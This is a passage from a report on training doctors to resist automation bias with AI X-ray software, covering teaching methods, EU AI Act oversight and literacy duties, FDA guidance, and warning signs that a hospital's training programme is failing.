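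DEFT-AI fits easily into ordinary ward teaching and makes trainees explain what they checked, but it relies on the supervisor to recognise when the AI was wrong. Supervisors can be misled too, as the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were, and discussing a case in which nobody has noticed the AI's error may only make everyone more confident. Practice cases avoid this problem if their correct answers are already known.

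Simulation with erroneous AI advice is failure-exposure training in a clinical setting, as in the invented hospital's course. The best evidence for it still comes from the spacecraft experiments with engineering students. The medical trials that planted errors did so to measure over-reliance, not to teach people to resist it. The pilot by Hayden and colleagues came closer to a classroom version, but it had no untrained group to compare with. The DEFT-AI questions could be used to structure the discussion after each simulated case.

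### What the law and official guidance require

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act are relevant to training. The Act distinguishes the provider, usually the company that develops a system, from the deployer, an organisation that uses it, such as a hospital.

#### Article 4: AI literacy

Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) relaxed this duty in July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*,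 the European Commission had wanted to remove the direct duty completely, but Parliament insisted on keeping it in this weaker form.

The duty does not require proof that training works, and it didn't before the change. The original text of Article 4 did not oblige employers to measure what their employees knew, according to Commission answers republished by the Spanish AI agency AESIA. Nor did organisations need to issue certificates, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*. The policy organisation interface goes further in its *AI Literacy Workplace Framework*, arguing for matching the required understanding to each worker's role and measuring it. Even that would not be enough for the invented hospital if it measured only doctors' understanding and not what they did when the software was wrong.

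#### Articles 14 and 26: human oversight

Articles 14 and 26 apply to high-risk systems, which would normally include software that reads X-rays. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it.

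Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this duty of awareness falls on the provider, although the bias occurs in the deployer's organisation and partly depends on conditions there. They expect the duty to be hard to enforce because it is difficult to prove that automation bias affected a decision, especially when nobody knows what the correct decision was. The experiments on warnings also suggest that a provider could make users aware of the bias without reducing their errors.

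According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers such as hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system's operation and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The article requires training but sets no test for it. The monitoring and logging duties are more useful for the programme, though a hospital that wants to compare override rates from year to year will have to keep its logs for longer.

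The Omnibus postponed both articles until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU product-safety laws, including medical devices, and until 2 December 2027 for the other high-risk uses the Act lists. Models already on sale by the relevant date can stay on the market without new obligations if their design does not change significantly, so the 2028 date may not bring a hospital's existing software under the rules. The Commission may limit Article 14 for medical devices where device law already gives equal protection, but this power does not extend to Article 26. As of October 2026, the literacy duty is the only one of the three in force.

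#### US guidance and professional bodies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approaches the problem through the software. Its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026, helps developers work out whether a product is a medical device under federal law. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), software is exempt from regulation as a device only if, among other things, it lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), so the chest X-ray reader would be a device even if clinicians could review the basis for its findings.

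The FDA's new guidance does not regulate clinical practice, as Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) notes, so it does not require a hospital to train its doctors or to prove that the training worked. Legal commentators differ on how the guidance treats automation bias. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed a discussion of automation bias as a factor in whether software merely supports a clinician's decision, while AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* reports that the FDA still highlights the danger of over-reliance, especially when time is short. Both can be true if the FDA stopped considering automation bias under that one criterion but still gives it as a reason for independent review.

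Professional bodies may expect more than the law requires. Their guidance differs between countries and specialties, so the hospital should ask the bodies that license and represent its doctors what they expect, in particular whether they want evidence of changed behaviour or only a record of training. Hospitals have their own reason to want evidence of changed behaviour, since AHRQ warns that clinicians don't always review AI output consistently.

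### Signs that the programme is failing

The most obvious sign that a course isn't working is a high score on it with no change in errors. Suppose the hospital's doctors average 92% in a quiz on automation bias, but trained doctors still follow 38% of the wrong outputs in the test and untrained doctors follow 40%. More lectures are unlikely to help. The hospital should first find out whether the doctors failed to check, or checked and did not recognise what they saw. Doctors who failed to check may need more time or quicker access to earlier X-rays. Doctors who checked but did not recognise what they saw need practice in reading the images.

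Training that leads doctors to reject the software's outputs indiscriminately can look successful because it lowers commission errors. But these doctors also reject more of the 28 correct outputs in the test, override far more than 34% of marked images at work, and order more scans that turn out to be normal. The remedy is practice with more correct outputs, especially surprising ones, and a reminder of how often the software is right.

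Managers may also start to treat attendance as a safeguard. The hospital's risk register might list "98% of staff trained" as its protection against missed collapsed lungs, and someone might then propose to save money by ending the radiologist's morning review of the night's X-rays. An attendance record can help show that the hospital has met its duty under Article 4, but it doesn't prevent a collapsed lung from being missed. The register should instead list the morning review and the person responsible for making sure it happens.
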